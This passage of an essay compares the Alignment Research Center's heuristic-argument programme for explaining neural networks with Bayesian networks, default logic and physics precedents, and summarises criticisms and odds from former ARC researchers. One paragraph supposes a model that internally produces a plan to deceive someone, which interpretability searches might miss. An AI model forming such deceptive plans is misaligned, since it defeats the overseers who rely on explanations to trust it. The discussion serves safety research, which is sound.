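McCarthy and Hayes objected to probability because the numbers are not ordinarily available. Nathwani, for example, had to supply the probabilities for Pathfinder 2 from experience, because nobody could have derived them from a definition of lymphoma. The numbers for a circuit are available in principle, because the circuit's definition fixes every correlation between its gates. A neural network's weights do the same once we choose a distribution of inputs, although in both cases the correlations are difficult to compute.

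Much of what made Bayesian networks attractive is therefore irrelevant to ARC. An expert could draw the graph, fill in each table separately, and notice when a missing arrow looked wrong. ARC has no missing knowledge to collect from an expert, but it could still use structure to shorten a calculation.

Even there, the graph is of limited help. In the networks that Wu and colleagues tested, every neuron depends on every neuron in the layer before, so the graph has no missing arrows between neighbouring layers. A clique tree for a network 256 neurons wide would be too large to use. The paper's estimates, which are ARC's best result so far, worked because random weights leave any two neurons only weakly correlated. A Bayesian network's graph can show that two variables are exactly independent, but not that they are nearly independent.

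When the default that birds fly fails for Tweety, the reason may be a broken wing that the program's knowledge doesn't mention. But when an estimate about a circuit fails, the reason must be somewhere in the circuit's definition. ARC also conjectures that whenever an independence assumption fails, some heuristic argument explains the failure and repairs the estimate.

Christiano and colleagues support this conjecture with the history of mathematics. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes divided by 4 leave a remainder of 3 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. The simplest argument implies that the two should be equally common. The explanation, which took many decades to recognise, is that the even split should hold for primes and their powers counted together. The square of an odd prime always leaves a remainder of 1, so the primes themselves must leave a remainder of 3 more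 often. Christiano and colleagues believe that most well-studied regularities in mathematics now have such an explanation. But mathematicians prefer to study subjects where they can make progress, so the record may make the conjecture look stronger than it is.

The objection about missing knowledge applies again when the inputs come from people, so ARC plans to learn the input distribution from samples. In the overview's simplest example, the inputs follow a normal distribution with a known variance and an unknown mean. The estimator uses the samples only to infer the mean, then computes the network's average output over the resulting distribution. Its squared error is smaller than if we ran the network on all the samples, though both errors fall in proportion to 1/T for T samples. The builders of QMR-DT divided the work similarly, taking disease frequencies from hospital records and using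 the Bayesian network for the rest.

### Critics and replies

Two people who worked at ARC have criticised its programme, but nobody seems to have done so by comparing it with the older methods. One of the two, a trainee there for about three months, came to think that the programme rested on a motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The modest claim was that simple statistical assumptions often work surprisingly well, in mathematics as elsewhere, and the bold one was that a single formal language could combine such assumptions with proofs. The trainee likened the step from the modest claim to the bold one to arguing that, because DNA interests both chemists and information theorists, some grand theory must unite the two fields.

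The trainee later withdrew part of the charge after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The conjecture that surprising behaviour always has a reason changed the trainee's mind. A circuit might always output 0 because part of it searches for counterexamples to a theorem, and fully explaining that behaviour requires a proof of the theorem. Another circuit may output 0 very often because a block of its gates behaves like a random function, and explaining that requires statistics. Listing all the possible reasons for a circuit's behaviour therefore requires both proofs and statistics.

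The trainee still expected Gödel's theorems and cryptography to rule out the most general versions, and thought twin primes were a misleading way to introduce the idea. In the trainee's view, whether one may treat two parts of a circuit as independent depends on the circuit, so someone has to establish it for each circuit. Default logicians had run into a similar problem when each new rule turned out to need its own exceptions.

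David Matolcsi, a researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left because he had become very sceptical of its plan. He worried most about facts that a network has simply learned from its data. For example, a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama", and no analysis of the model can explain why a man of that name became famous. We have to take such facts as given when we explain the model. But if we also take as given that "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to", the explanation is worthless for safety, and he saw no principled way to decide which facts we may assume.

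He also doubted that a search for explanations would focus on the right things. A model might encode that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding any connection between them. A search that rewards good explanations could then use up its compute rediscovering gravity, which the model doesn't represent, and never reach the part of the model that produces a plan to deceive someone.

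Matolcsi also questioned the conjecture about reasons. ARC had looked for exceptions among famous mathematical statements, and the most troubling was the Hadamard conjecture. This is the claim that for every multiple of 4 there is a square table of that size, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Most mathematicians expect it to be true, but nobody at ARC could find a simple argument for it. ARC therefore had to believe that either the Hadamard conjecture is false or everyone had overlooked a simple reason for it.

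In 2025 ARC expected to accept some logical facts without explanation, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. In 2026 it took the bolder position that everything in a purely computational setting has to be explained. If losing the queen makes a model 96.2 percent less likely to beat a given opponent, an estimator should predict that figure more accurately than someone who plays out a set of games. Only facts about outside data may be taken as given, and the search should prefer simple ones such as "Obama follows Barack", which takes up a tiny part of a model, to ones such as "the model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself.

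ARC also dropped the idea of dividing a budget among things to explain. It now hopes for one explanation, about as long as the list of the network's weights, that would help to answer any typical question about the network. The explanation would leave out unimportant details, which the estimator would handle by computing for longer. This target is clearer, so failure is easier to recognise. But the change mostly moves the difficulty behind Matolcsi's worry to an earlier step, because the plan now depends on explaining trained networks in full, which nobody has done for a non-trivial case.

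The two sides are not very far apart on the odds. Matolcsi put the chance that the ambitious plan works at about zero and reported that his colleagues usually said 10 to 20 percent. Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, gave its most ambitious goals about a 10 percent chance of succeeding before broadly superhuman AI makes the work obsolete. He is fairly confident that good explanations exist, but gives less than even odds that finding one is not much harder than training the network it explains. He also thinks that if ARC fails, there is a significant chance it will know within 6 to 12 months.

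### How much one precedent can show

Anyone who compares ARC's method with Bayesian networks and default logic already knows that Bayesian networks prevailed, and may mistake their features for the reasons they won. Bayesian networks used numbers and made their assumptions explicit, but certainty factors also used numbers, and Reiter's rules also made their assumptions explicit. Nobody tested Bayesian networks and default logic on the same problems, and a comparison that ended in 2015 instead of 1995 would have had neural networks as the winner.

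A different precedent would also give a different impression. Physicists have presumed independence for more than a century to predict how gases behave, with great success. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with 15 billiard balls that start at random places on the left half of a frictionless table, moving in random directions. An exact description needs 60 numbers, four for the position and velocity of each ball. If we treat the balls as independent, we need only track the distribution of one ball's four numbers. The calculation predicts that after 20 seconds each ball is almost equally likely to be on either half.

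Even this successful estimate misses a rare case, in which all the balls start out moving almost straight up and down the table, so they stay on the left and never collide. The estimate leaves this case out because it gives each pair of balls a fresh chance to collide at every moment. The imbalance it predicts shrinks exponentially with time t, but the chance of the neglected case shrinks only like 1/t¹⁵, so after long enough, nearly all of the real imbalance comes from that case. The presumption of independence is therefore excellent for estimating the typical outcome but bad for estimating the probability of a very rare one, which is what ARC wants to estimate.

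Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much a single precedent should change anyone's estimate. Suppose someone starts from Christiano's 10 percent and thinks that methods that will succeed are twice as likely as methods that will fail to resemble Bayesian networks this closely. The resemblance then raises the probability of success to 18 percent. If the ratio is 1.5 instead of 2, the probability rises to 14 percent. Nobody has measured the ratio, and it could easily be 1 or less, since heuristic arguments also resemble default logic and certainty factors.

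The mathematical parallels are more reliable because they do not depend on the number of precedents. MYCIN's formula still fails on an OR gate with a shared input, as it did in 1976, and exact inference in a large circuit with many loops is as hard for ARC as it was for Cooper.
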